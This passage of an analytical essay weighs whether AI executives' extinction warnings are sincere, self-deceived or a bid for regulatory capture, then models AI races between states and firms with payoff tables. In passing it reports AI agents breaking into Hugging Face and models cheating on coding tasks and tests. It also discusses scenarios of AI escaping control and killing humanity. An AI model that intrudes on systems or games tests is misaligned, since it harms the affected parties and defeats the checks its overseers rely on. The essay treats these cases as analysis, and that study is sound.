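The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capability to cause immediate harm also rose, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, although the 0.12 increase was not statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses.

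One result did suggest that reading about extinction distracts people from immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed significance after the correction (p = 0.051). The third and largest experiment found no such drop. Its participants also considered immediate harms much more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read.

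These experiments are good evidence against the idea that a few alarming headlines make people forget about bias or job losses. They can't show what years of such headlines do, or what happens in a legislature. Participants can rate both kinds of danger as serious, but a committee with time for only one AI bill has to choose between them. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that the results are evidence against distraction in individuals but don't settle its effect on funding, official agendas and regulators' attention.

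In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) found little evidence that talk of extinction distracts politicians from AI's current harms. Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems, but vetoed the one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. Swoboda and colleagues also argue that distraction would be a risky strategy for a company, because frightening voters and politicians would probably lead to more regulation of AI. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, so this group has a stake as well. Their examples show that politicians can hear about extinction and still legislate on deepfakes, but not which other laws would have passed if nobody had mentioned extinction.

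### Baptists and bootleggers

Critics who allege regulatory capture accept that alarm leads to regulation and say that this is its purpose. They often borrow a model that the American economist Bruce Yandle described in 1983. Some places in the American South banned the sale of alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the bans because they thought Sunday drinking was wrong, and their support gave politicians a respectable reason to pass them. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, profited because the bans closed their legal competitors for a day. The two groups never had to meet, and the Baptists could be entirely sincere.

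The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied the "Baptists and bootleggers" model to AI in his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. His Baptists are people who truly believe that AI threatens humanity. His bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if the government protected a small cartel of approved AI companies from start-ups and open-source software. He suspected that some apparent Baptists were bootleggers too, since universities and campaign groups pay them to raise the alarm. He argued that bootleggers usually win, citing the banking reforms that followed the 2008 financial crisis, after which the banks that were "too big to fail" grew bigger. Andreessen's own firm invests in AI start-ups, which a cartel would hurt.

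A safety rule could have this effect by costing small companies a larger share of their money. If the government required $20 million of testing before a company could release a model, a start-up that had raised $30 million would lose two-thirds of its money. Anthropic would spend less than 0.2 per cent of its revenue for the second quarter of 2026, which was over $11.5 billion according to the Los Angeles Times. If the rule applied only to the largest models, however, Anthropic would have to pay for testing and the start-up would not. The effect therefore depends on how the rule is worded, and Luria believes that Anthropic and OpenAI are now big enough both to encourage regulation and to "control what that regulation looks like".

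David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was the White House's AI adviser and now co-chairs President Trump's science council, has made this accusation most forcefully. In May 2025 he called loss of control over AI and mass unemployment "legitimate things to worry about", but said that Anthropic hyped them beyond the evidence because it had an agenda. That October he accused the company of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". In August 2026 he attacked a plan, which he attributed to Amodei and Hassabis, for a body that would test models before release. He compared the body to the office where Americans queue for driving licences, and predicted that it would delay every new model and let China win. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) reproduces all three statements.

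After Amodei's September essay, Sacks proposed a test of Anthropic's and OpenAI's sincerity. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) quotes his reply. The two companies lead the field, he wrote, so they can slow it down without a law, and if they don't, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", or an election stunt. This is a fair challenge to anyone who claims that only a government can stop them, but it is less useful as a test, because a sincere executive might also refuse to slow down alone. The analyst Dan Ives told investors that if the two companies paused, Meta and other developers could use the time to catch up. An executive who feared extinction would want a rule that bound those rivals, and so would one who wanted to protect her market share.

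A more basic limit of Yandle's model is that it explains who gains from a law but not whether the danger is real, just as a bootlegger's profits don't show whether drinking is harmful. The comparison between AI executives and bootleggers is also awkward, because the executives warn about the product they sell, which bootleggers seldom do.

### Relief from existing laws

Huang accuses the companies of wanting fewer legal duties. In the CBS interview where he dismissed extinction by 2030, he told people to "read between the lines" of the calls for a slowdown. "They're asking to be relieved of the laws we do have," he said, according to Financial Express. A week later he told the journalist Ezra Klein that AI companies should get no relief from antitrust law, which limits agreements between competitors, or from product liability, which lets people sue over harm from defective products.

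CNA's *AI firms should not get regulatory waivers, Nvidia CEO says on podcast*, a Reuters report, confirms that Amodei's essay asked for an antitrust waiver so that companies could work together on safety. It reports only that officials such as Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent say AI firms have asked for protection from liability, and it doesn't name those firms.

The antitrust request is hard to interpret because the companies would need the same waiver whether they wanted to form a cartel, as Sacks alleges, or sincerely wanted to slow down together. Competitors who agree to produce less can usually charge more, which is why the law is suspicious of such agreements. The companies have reason to worry about antitrust law, because Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO says 'we have to shut the labs down'* reports that several already face an antitrust lawsuit over their plans to slow development.

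Sacks accuses the companies of seeking official approval that "supersedes product liability", which suggests how a safety regime could reduce their liability without an explicit exemption. In 2008 the US Supreme Court held that federal approval of a medical device blocked many state-law claims against its manufacturer. If Congress wrote a similar law for AI, a company whose model had passed the official tests might have a strong defence when the model caused harm.

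Wanting such a defence is still a strange reason to exaggerate the risk, since victims' lawyers could quote the warnings in court. A company that cared only about lawsuits would do better to call its models safe. Sacks himself explains the slowdown differently. He says the companies face "massive product-liability exposure" if their models enable a serious cyberattack, and that customers want more predictable products after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. If he is right, part of the danger is real, and that gives the companies a selfish reason to slow down.

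Huang, too, takes some of the danger seriously. He told Klein that if the companies could not contain their experiments, "we have to shut the labs down", because the damage would be too great. He thinks the companies can contain them and that existing law gives them enough reason to do so. Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face in September 2026 gave him a stake in strong liability law, in addition to his stake in chip sales.

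### Kokotajlo's complaint

Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and now runs an AI safety advocacy group, distrusts the companies' warnings even though he thinks extinction is a serious possibility. He told the Associated Press that the talk is a way to "dissipate and redirect this political will that has built up" instead of using it to do something good. On this view, the companies tell a frightened public that they are frightened too and present a plan, and legislators then feel less pressure to write their own law. An executive could have this effect even while describing the risk accurately.

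The details of the September plan give him some support. Amodei and Altman promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies, but they would set the terms of the audits and choose the auditors. Conrad Stosz, who used to lead the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal agency that tests models, pointed out that they were not asking for more oversight from that agency. Stosz now works for Transluce, which evaluates models for AI companies, and he said that even people in his field were unsure what access they would get. Sacks makes a related complaint that METR, a non-profit that Amodei suggested could check Anthropic's work, is too close to the company's investors and staff to be independent.

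Sacks also suggested that Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, which set off the September debate, was "orchestrated" (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). Kokotajlo says he advised Coxon before the resignation, so Coxon did not act entirely alone. But Kokotajlo is among the companies' harshest critics, and his involvement is not evidence that Anthropic arranged the resignation.

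Anthropic answers that it has called for regulation for several years, and OpenAI points to its recent pause in training its most advanced models. The warnings also may not have used up any political will. According to the Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, Democratic governors were already rushing to show that they took the warnings seriously.

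## The case that leaders mean what they say, and may still deceive themselves

On 15 October 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten that accusations that AI leaders exaggerate the risk for hype, distraction or regulatory capture are all "clearly false". He gave three reasons: experts with no tie to the big AI companies are just as worried as the people who run them, the leaders now giving warnings gave the same ones before they had companies, and the alleged plots, if real, would be "incredibly dumb".

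As evidence that independent experts are worried too, Alexander cites the alarm of Hinton and Bengio and a survey in which over half of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, saw at least a 10 per cent chance of extinction or something comparable. He says neither man was affiliated with a major AI company, which isn't quite right, since Hinton worked at Google until 2023. But Hinton gave up that job to warn people, and others have given up more. Kokotajlo refused to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI, though refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. His refusal was a costly signal, an act that reveals a belief because it would be expensive for someone who didn't hold it. It shows what Kokotajlo believed but is weaker evidence about colleagues who stayed, some of whom were less worried, while others were just as worried and found a reason to stay.

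The claim about timing bears more directly on the leaders. Amodei was discussing the danger of superintelligence in 2013, when he had no job in technology, and Altman called it probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival in early 2015, before OpenAI existed. Before Hubinger joined Anthropic, he worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned of extinction. Tax records in ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* list him as an employee from 2020 to 2022. Amodei can't have invented a belief in 2013 to sell a product that Anthropic launched ten years later, but he could still choose when and how loudly to voice it with a share listing in mind.

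The plots would be foolish because warnings invite regulation and give victims' lawyers something to quote. Mowshowitz (thezvi), in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, adds that AI companies discourage their own staff from talking about extinction, mainly through cultural pressure. A company that wanted to spread alarm would do the opposite. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier developers signed a letter asking for tools to slow AI development if necessary. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. It does not mention extinction. This is strong evidence against a campaign to frighten the public as much as possible. It is weaker evidence against a company letting its chief executive give a measured warning while stopping junior staff from giving a frightening one, because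 companies control what their staff say about most subjects.

If Alexander is right on all three points, the leaders probably mean what they say. Some of their harshest critics agree. The Dossier's *AI Doomers Don't Want to Stop AI. They Want to Control It* is hostile to the people giving warnings but describes most of them as sincere. Hubinger wrote, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans," according to Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible*.

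Sincere people can be wrong. Agreement from outsiders is some evidence that the leaders are right, but outsiders who read the same essays and attend the same conferences may share the same mistakes. Alexander's evidence also concerns only one belief, that AI might kill everyone. The decision to build it depends on other beliefs too, such as that a worse company would build it anyway, that a company must lead the field to make AI safe, or that its safeguards are good enough. A leader could have come to believe in the danger when he had nothing to gain, but formed these other beliefs when he had a fortune at stake.

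### How a stake affects judgement

The economists Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein reviewed experiments on self-serving judgement in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (1997). In one, they and their colleagues gave pairs of students the same papers from a Texas lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist sought $100,000 from a driver, and assigned one student to each side. Before negotiating a settlement, each student privately guessed what a judge would award. Those playing the motorcyclist guessed about $14,500 higher on average than those playing the driver, even though both earned a bonus for guessing accurately.

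In another version, some pairs learned their roles before reading the papers and others afterwards. The guesses differed by about $18,600 among pairs who knew their roles first and about $6,900 among the others. Of the pairs who knew first, 28 per cent failed to settle, compared with 6 per cent of the others. Much of the bias therefore seems to arise while people read and decide what each fact means. Making students list the weaknesses in their own case helped a great deal, but telling them about the bias didn't, because they expected it mainly in their opponents.

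Amodei formed his views on the danger of AI before he ran Anthropic, much like a student who read the papers before learning his role. But he has judged whether Anthropic makes the world safer as its chief executive since 2021. His early statements therefore make his warnings credible but do little to make his reasons for building AI credible. The comparison with the students is imperfect because they were playing for a few dollars and a judge had reviewed their case. With far more at stake and no judge to correct her, an executive could well be more biased than they were.

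*Mindful Economics* (2016), by Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole, offers a theory of why such errors last. It treats beliefs as assets that people value for comfort and motivation as well as accuracy. People protect a valuable belief by avoiding information that might damage it and by explaining away bad news. A false belief harms the person who holds it when it leads to a worse decision, so people can most easily keep false beliefs about things their own choices barely affect. An executive who thinks rivals will build superintelligence whatever she does believes that stopping would change almost nothing. She therefore has little practical reason to examine her doubts, and examining them would be painful.

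Bénabou's *Groupthink* (2013) explains how denial can spread through an organisation. When colleagues' recklessness endangers everyone, their denial makes the truth harder for others to accept. An engineer who accepts that the project is dangerous must also accept that she can't stop it and may die from it. She therefore has more reason to deny the danger than if her colleagues were careful. The theory describes a tendency, so it can't establish that any particular engineer is in denial.

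### "Someone worse will build it"

The argument that a worse company would build dangerous AI anyway deserves a serious answer. Several companies in at least two countries are trying to build superintelligence, and the employees' letter described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" down. People without an AI company also defend versions of the argument, including Alexander, in an essay against what he calls SURA ("stop unilaterally and raise awareness"). In *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Mowshowitz summarises Alexander's argument as saying that a worldwide pause would be best but probably won't happen. On this view, survival without a pause may depend on having worried people inside the leading companies, so telling them all to quit could be disastrous. Mowshowitz replies that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs "a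 damn good reason" to continue, and that people who resign and raise the alarm have plainly had an effect.

An executive who uses the argument to justify building has to believe several separate things.

| What she must believe | Evidence that would bear on it | Why the belief suits her |
|---|---|---|
| A rival will build the system if her company stops | Rivals' models, computing power and staff | She isn't responsible for whether it exists |
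| Stopping would gain little time | How far rivals lag, and how much they rely on copying her | Stopping looks like a pointless sacrifice |
| The rival would be more dangerous | Independent tests of both companies' models and security | Her company comes out as the responsible one |
| Her company's presence makes the race safer overall | Very little, since nobody can observe the race without it | Every new product becomes a contribution to safety |
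| She would do less good by stopping publicly | The effects of past resignations and pauses | She can reject the option that costs her most |

It is easy to check that a leading developer has rivals, but harder to estimate how much time would be gained if the leader stopped, even if outsiders know that a rival is six months behind. The rival owes some of its speed to the leader, because it can imitate the leader's models and because the leader's success persuades investors to fund it. If the leader stopped, the rival might take much longer than six months to catch up.

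The comparison with a "worse" company is especially open to bias because the executive chooses which company to imagine. She may picture one in a reckless dictatorship, when her customers and researchers would more likely go to another American company much like her own. And if every frontier developer believes that its rivals are more dangerous, most of them must be wrong. OpenAI's founders worried about leaving the technology to Google, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety, but both groups added a competitor to the race they hoped to make safer.

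Very small differences in risk can determine whether that trade is worthwhile. Suppose the risk of extinction is 10 per cent if a careful company builds superintelligence first and 12 per cent if its only rival does. If the careful company stays out of the race, the risk is 12 per cent. If it joins with an even chance of winning, the risk falls to 11 per cent, as long as competition doesn't make either company hurry. If hurrying adds more than one percentage point to the risk, joining makes extinction more likely.

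More generally, joining reduces the risk only if

p × (r − c) > h

where p is the chance that the careful company gets there first, r is the risk if the rival does, c is the risk if the careful company does, and h is the risk that the extra haste adds. Defenders of the argument would add other benefits, such as safety research that rivals copy. But nobody can estimate any of these quantities to within a percentage point. If the careful company's true risk is also 12 per cent, an executive who flatters it by two points will think that joining makes humanity safer when it does nothing of the kind.

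People who worry about AI haven't always examined such reasoning closely. *What just happened?*, a critique from inside the safety community, describes people who accepted arguments about how to make advanced AI go well and almost never objected when those arguments were misused. It names Alexander as an early exception because he objected to OpenAI. If potential critics held back, the argument's popularity among this group is weaker evidence that it is sound.

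"We must lead to make it safe" adds the claim that being ahead gives a company influence it could not get otherwise. Its researchers can study the most capable models, and its practices may become the industry's standard. Outsiders could check whether the research needs the newest model and whether the company uses its lead for safety work or for the next release. The Dossier complains that people who fear AI always conclude that they and their friends should be in charge of it. That coincidence is suspicious, but advice that benefits the adviser can still be right, as it often is when a surgeon recommends surgery.

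Amodei has recently moved away from the idea that safeguards alone are enough. In the September essay quoted in Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, he wrote that companies must slow the growth of AI's capabilities so that work on preventing risks "has time to keep up". His reasons included the Hugging Face attack and the prospect of AI improving itself. This is some evidence that he can give up a convenient belief. But he proposed that companies slow down together, so he could lose confidence in the safeguards and still believe that stopping alone would be useless. Kim writes in *Everyone wants to slow AI down. Nobody wants to lead the way* that no one wants to be the first to slow down.

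### Advocates and critics outside the leading companies

The same questions apply to people who campaign against superintelligence and to people who mock the campaign, and one exchange raised them about both groups. In November 2025 the founders of Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work with AI, attacked *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. The book's central claim is that current training methods would give a superintelligence alien preferences, and that it would kill everyone while pursuing them.

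Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that no behaviour could count against this theory. Yudkowsky and Soares attribute an AI's misbehaviour to its alien drives, and say that a friendly AI may only be playing a role. By that reasoning, Barnett and colleagues write, a co-worker who brings in homemade cookies might be planning to poison the office. They also point out that the misbehaviour the book lists as evidence, such as cheating on coding tasks, is recognisably human. One reader replied that the dangerous behaviour may not appear until systems are far more capable, so its absence today proves little. The Hugging Face attack did not settle the matter, because Yudkowsky and Soares can see alien drives in it, while Barnett and colleagues had already listed cheating to score well on a test among the plausible risks.

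Readers soon moved from the argument to the motives behind it. One said that people who stand to gain enormous sums, such as the founders of an AI company, deserve little attention. Another replied that the same logic applied to MIRI, which paid Yudkowsky $600,000 a year and Soares $235,000, and would lose its donors if they announced that the risk was low. Both figures match the tax filings that ProPublica has collected.

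| Year | Yudkowsky's pay | Soares's pay | Donations to MIRI | MIRI's spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $166,490 | $129,916 | $25.8 million | $6.8 million |
| 2022 | $188,233 | $166,575 | $1.6 million | $5.3 million |
| 2023 | $573,477 | $206,615 | $1.2 million | $6.9 million |
| 2024 | $599,970 | $236,614 | $0.6 million | $6.5 million |

Yudkowsky's pay tripled in 2023 while donations to MIRI were falling, and in 2024 it slightly exceeded everything the institute received from donors. MIRI was living on its savings. Its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2025) shows net assets of $15.2 million at the end of 2024 after a loss of about $5 million, enough for roughly three more years at that rate. Warning about AI did not bring MIRI much money in those years. But an organisation with three years of savings has good reason to want new donors, and the figures end before the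 book came out.

The return also describes MIRI's purpose in terms that would still apply if AI turned out to pose little risk. The stated mission is to ensure that smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive impact, and it still includes building such an intelligence "as necessary". But MIRI's communications staff explain existential risk to the public, and they would have much less to do if that risk turned out to be small.

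Yudkowsky's defenders thought he could earn as much elsewhere, while the founders of Mechanize might become billionaires if they succeeded. Yudkowsky mentioned a separate gift of cryptocurrency, which he thought was partly meant to leave him free to change his mind. He said he had changed MIRI's mission twice. The first time was in 2001, when MIRI's main funder was backing a plan to build AI as fast as possible, and Yudkowsky told the funder that making AI safe might be a problem in its own right. This is decent evidence that he will risk money for a belief, but both changes were towards more alarm, so neither shows how he would respond to reassuring evidence.

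Matthew Barnett of Mechanize replied that he had publicly doubted the case for AI risk since at least 2023, before he planned to start a company. Alexander defends Amodei similarly, by citing his early record. If that defence clears Amodei, it should clear Barnett too, yet the two disagree profoundly about the danger. At least one of them is badly wrong, and his company can't have caused the original error. Another reader noted that Barnett's defence works better against a charge of lying than one of self-deception, because people will sacrifice a lot to preserve a flattering self-image.

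Barnett also argued that friends and colleagues influence such beliefs more than money does. Reputation probably matters too. Yudkowsky has spent two decades becoming known for his warnings, and he would lose more than a salary by admitting that they were mistaken. Critics of alarm also have reputations to protect. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* is by two writers who claim no special knowledge of AI but have spent much of their careers disputing environmentalists' predictions of catastrophe. They expect the new danger to look much like old ones. Their experience may have taught them either to recognise exaggeration or to see it everywhere.

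Laboratory research suggests how much people's wishes can affect the way they test a claim. Dawson, Gilovich and Regan (2002) asked people to test a rule by choosing which cards to turn over. Most people fail this puzzle because they look for cards that fit the rule. When the rule implied that the participants themselves might die young, about half chose the cards that could disprove it, compared with about 15 per cent of those it did not threaten. An optimist about AI may likewise look harder for evidence against a frightening test result. A pessimist may do the same with a report that a model has become safer, if he values being one of the few people brave enough to face the truth.

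Small biases can also add up. Someone forming a view on extinction chooses how to frame the question, whom to read, which arguments to take seriously, how strictly to judge them and what to remember. Suppose a person's wishes shift the odds by a factor of 1.2 at each of these five stages, always in the same direction. Two people with opposite wishes, who would both have put the risk at 10 per cent without bias, would end up at about 22 per cent and 4 per cent. Arguing with people who disagree could correct some of this, but people tend to trust experts who already share their views.

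The way someone sets up the problem may matter more than any single piece of evidence. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith listed six things that must all happen for AI to cause a catastrophe, and multiplied their probabilities to get about 5 per cent, an estimate he later raised. Soares, writing the same year, listed things that must all go right for humanity to survive, and put the chance of disaster above 90 per cent. Both approaches are reasonable, but they can give opposite answers. Six steps with a 60 per cent chance each have a combined probability of about 5 per cent, which is the chance of disaster if the steps lead to catastrophe, but the chance of survival if they lead to safety. Anyone who hopes for one of those answers has a motive to make only the list that produces it.

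## Whether governments share an interest in preventing extinction

Executives often excuse building dangerous AI by saying that a rival would build it anyway. A government can't say the same of rivals at home, because one law can bind them all, but it can say so of rivals abroad. Officials who refuse to limit AI may therefore be reasoning well or badly, depending partly on whether other governments would want the same limits.

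### The common-interest argument

Extinction would kill the citizens of every state, including the state whose AI caused it. Even rival governments would each want to stop anyone from building such a system if they believed in the danger.

The physicist Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, calls the contest to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) a "suicide race". "If you manage to go extinct who cares if you're Chinese, French, or American," he told Euronews (2024). Tegmark (2024), in *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project*, attacks a proposal to Congress for a crash programme to build AGI. He argues that a system better than humans at general thinking would also be better at AI research, so it could improve and copy itself very quickly. Nobody knows how to control such a system, he says, and competitors in a race would have no time to learn, so the winner would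 lose control of what it had built.

Tegmark also appeals to rulers' love of power. Web Summit's *US and China will intervene to halt ‘suicide race’ of AGI* (2024) reports his view that neither the Chinese government nor the US government would ever let one of its own companies build something that could overthrow it. He predicted that each would impose safety standards on its own companies, and that the two would then press the rest of the world to sign a moratorium. This argument applies even to a dictator who cares nothing about future generations. But a ruler who loves power also fears domination by a foreign rival, which is the main reason to race to build AGI.

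Yudkowsky and Soares expect superintelligence to kill everyone. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on their book's website, they write that no state would refuse a ban if its leaders understood the threat. They give the example of North Korea, which broke international law to get nuclear weapons but hasn't used them, because nobody would win a nuclear war. They concede that a reckless government might build superintelligence if it saw a 95 per cent chance of great wealth and power and a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone, and that some government may see the odds that way. But they think that government would be wrong, because no one is close to being able to control such a machine.

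If a leader still disagrees, Yudkowsky and Soares propose that a coalition of major powers treat any attempt to build superintelligence as a threat to their lives, and use force if necessary. An essay in Persuasion suggests milder measures, such as export controls and sanctions. Yudkowsky and Soares cite the American strike on Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025 as a precedent for using force. The strike shows that a strong state can attack a weaker one's programme, but the United States and China could each retaliate with nuclear weapons, so neither could safely attack the other. A ban would therefore depend on those two countries agreeing first.

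### Where interests diverge

Critics of the common-interest argument reply that governments can all want to prevent extinction and still prefer different policies. Governments may disagree about the size of the risk, stand to lose different amounts by falling behind in AI, or plan over different time horizons.

Analysts disagree about how much a state would lose by falling behind in AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reviews the dispute. Some analysts fear that a state with superintelligence could find and destroy a rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build a perfect missile defence, leaving the rival with no nuclear deterrent. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat even a superintelligence. Others expect spies to steal the technology before the leader can exploit it. Governments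 can't count AI capability as they count missiles, so two of them may disagree about who is ahead.

Rendall and his co-authors oppose racing China to superintelligence because the United States might lose the race, start a war or lose control of the AI. They also say that China does not yet appear bent on racing. If they are right, American officials who race because they assume China is racing may provoke China into doing so.

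Officials also have personal reasons to look only a few years ahead. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) quotes a 2007 article in which Jason Matheny warns that policymakers may not plan far beyond the current administration. Matheny also calls extinction risk a market failure because whoever pays to reduce it gets no noticeable benefit. A minister who allows rapid development can claim credit for this year's growth, while any catastrophe may come after she has left office.

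### A two-state game

A simple game shows how much these differences matter. The numbers are invented for illustration.

Two states each choose whether to race or hold back. If only one races and nothing goes wrong, it gains V by leading and the other loses D by falling behind. Extinction costs each state L. The chance of extinction is p1 if one state races and p2 if both do. If both hold back, or both race to a tie and survive, each gets 0. A state's expected results are then:

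- Racing alone: (1 − p1)V − p1L
- Holding back while the other races: −(1 − p1)D − p1L
- Racing while the other races: −p2L
- Holding back while the other holds back: 0

Suppose V and D are both 10 and L is 100, so extinction is ten times as bad as falling behind. If p1 is 5 per cent, a state that races alone has an expected payoff of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100, or 4.5. The table shows the results for three pairs of risks.

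| Risk if one races, if both race | Race against a restrained rival | Hold back against a restrained rival | Race against a racing rival | Hold back against a racing rival | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, 10% | 4.5 | 0 | −10 | −14.5 | Race, whatever the rival does |
| 12%, 16% | −3.2 | 0 | −16 | −20.8 | Copy the rival |
| 20%, 30% | −12 | 0 | −30 | −28 | Hold back, whatever the rival does |

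At the lowest risks, each state does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get −10 instead of the 0 they would get if neither raced. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Both governments fully understand the danger and would prefer that neither raced, but each would gain by cheating on a promise to stop, so they would need an agreement with inspections and penalties.

At the middle levels of risk, each state prefers to do whatever its rival does. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence is a "trust dilemma" of this kind, in which mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable. With these numbers, a state should hold back only if it is more than 60 per cent sure that its rival will. Diplomats could help by making each side's restraint easier for the other to see.

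When the risk of extinction is highest, each state should hold back even if the other races. A treaty is then unnecessary as long as both governments know the risk, which is close to what Tegmark predicts.

Suppose the highest risks are the true ones, but one government believes the lowest. It races and expects to gain 4.5. If its rival knows the truth and holds back, the mistaken government's real expected result is −12, when it could have had 0 by holding back. The rival gets −28 despite choosing correctly. If both governments make the mistake, both race and each gets −30. Either one would have done better by holding back, even alone, because it would then have got −28.

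We can't tell from a government's decision to race whether it underestimated the risk because of motivated reasoning or because it reasoned honestly from poor evidence, since racing is the right choice for anyone who believes the lowest risk estimates. Overestimating the risk can also leave a government worse off. If the lowest estimates are correct and the rival races, a government that believes the highest ones holds back and gets −14.5, when racing would have given it −10.

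Governments that agree on the risks can also make different choices. With risks of 20 and 30 per cent, a state that expects to be conquered if it falls behind might set D at 20. It would still not race alone, but it would race if its rival did. A government that cares little about what happens after the next election might treat extinction as a loss of only 30 points instead of 100, and would then race whatever its rival did.

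### Does a bigger catastrophe deter states?

A government facing a restrained rival should race only if p1 is below V/(V + L), which is about 9 per cent here. If the rival is already racing, the government should join only if the expected loss added by its own entry, (p2 − p1)L, is less than the expected loss from falling behind, (1 − p1)D. Even if the total risk is enormous, holding back does little to reduce it when a second racer would add little.

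Yudkowsky and Soares' position leads to an awkward case in which one racer makes extinction 95 per cent likely and a second adds nothing to the risk. No state should race first, but once one does, the other gets −95 by racing and −95.5 by holding back, so it has a slight reason to join. It would do far better to stop the first racer. Yudkowsky and Soares insist on this option, but the game leaves it out.

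Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, uses similar reasoning to model two states deciding when to deploy AGI. The first to deploy takes everything, and a catastrophe would ruin both. If a state would suffer the catastrophe whether it deployed or waited, that harm doesn't affect its choice, which then depends only on its fear of coming second. Tan concludes that smaller disasters during the race would not slow it either. In another version of the paper, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a larger catastrophe widens the range of conditions in which states race even though they expect racing to leave them worse off.

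*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches nearly the opposite result. It models two states that choose between pausing completely and racing with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. Each state wants a moratorium out of self-interest if it thinks losing control would be bad enough. Pausing is also more attractive when the winner would gain less, or when there is moderate uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence. The incentive to race is strongest when the two states are nearly level.

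These models differ largely because of their assumptions about waiting. Tan assumes that a state that waits faces the same danger as one that deploys, while in the other model a state that pauses makes catastrophe less likely. Whether waiting reduces the danger probably depends on how far ahead the leader is and, as with competing companies, on how much its rival copies from it.

Roussel and colleagues also describe a case that can't arise between identical states. A leader that fears catastrophe may pause while it is ahead, while a laggard sees a chance to overtake and races. The leader could then honestly report that its restraint had encouraged its rival. Two of the researchers work with Tegmark's institute, which campaigns for a moratorium, and their paper has not been peer-reviewed. But its central result is conditional, so a sceptic can accept it and still think that governments see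 losing control as much less damaging.

### How competition erodes caution

States in an AI race also choose how careful to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models that choice for any number of competing teams, which could be companies or countries.

Each team has some ability to build AI, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum called μ. It also picks a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, ability minus safety, builds its AI first. The AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise. A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e stands for enmity. With e at 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and with e at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

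Suppose first that no team knows anyone's ability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it, because the AI works with probability s whoever builds it. The cut also raises the chance of disaster by ε in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which is 1/n of the time if there are n teams. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, which happens at

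s = μ/(en)

or at full safety if that number is above 1. More teams and more enmity therefore both mean less caution. A larger μ means more caution, because ability then matters more and cutting corners helps less.

Armstrong and his co-authors also worked out what happens when each team knows its own ability and when all teams know everyone's. The table uses their formulas with μ set at 1.5.

| Teams and enmity | Chance of disaster if nobody knows any team's ability | If each team knows only its own | If everyone knows everyone's |
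|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 40% | 58% | 54% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |

The race becomes more dangerous when teams know their own or each other's abilities. A team that knows only its own ability takes large risks if that ability is low, since it has little other hope of winning. When everyone's ability is public, the leader cuts safety if the runner-up is close behind. This creates a problem for arms control, because inspectors who check that a rival is keeping an agreement may also learn how close the two sides are in ability. If the agreement then collapses, both sides could race harder than before. But Armstrong and colleagues point out that secrecy can also make it harder to build trust, and therefore to reach an agreement.

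In the two-state game, winning is worth 10, a rival's victory −10 and extinction −100. These values imply an enmity of only about 0.18, because a rival's victory is much closer in value to winning than to extinction. Even so, with two teams and μ at 1.5, the chance of disaster is about 21 per cent if each team knows only its own ability and 12 per cent if abilities are public.

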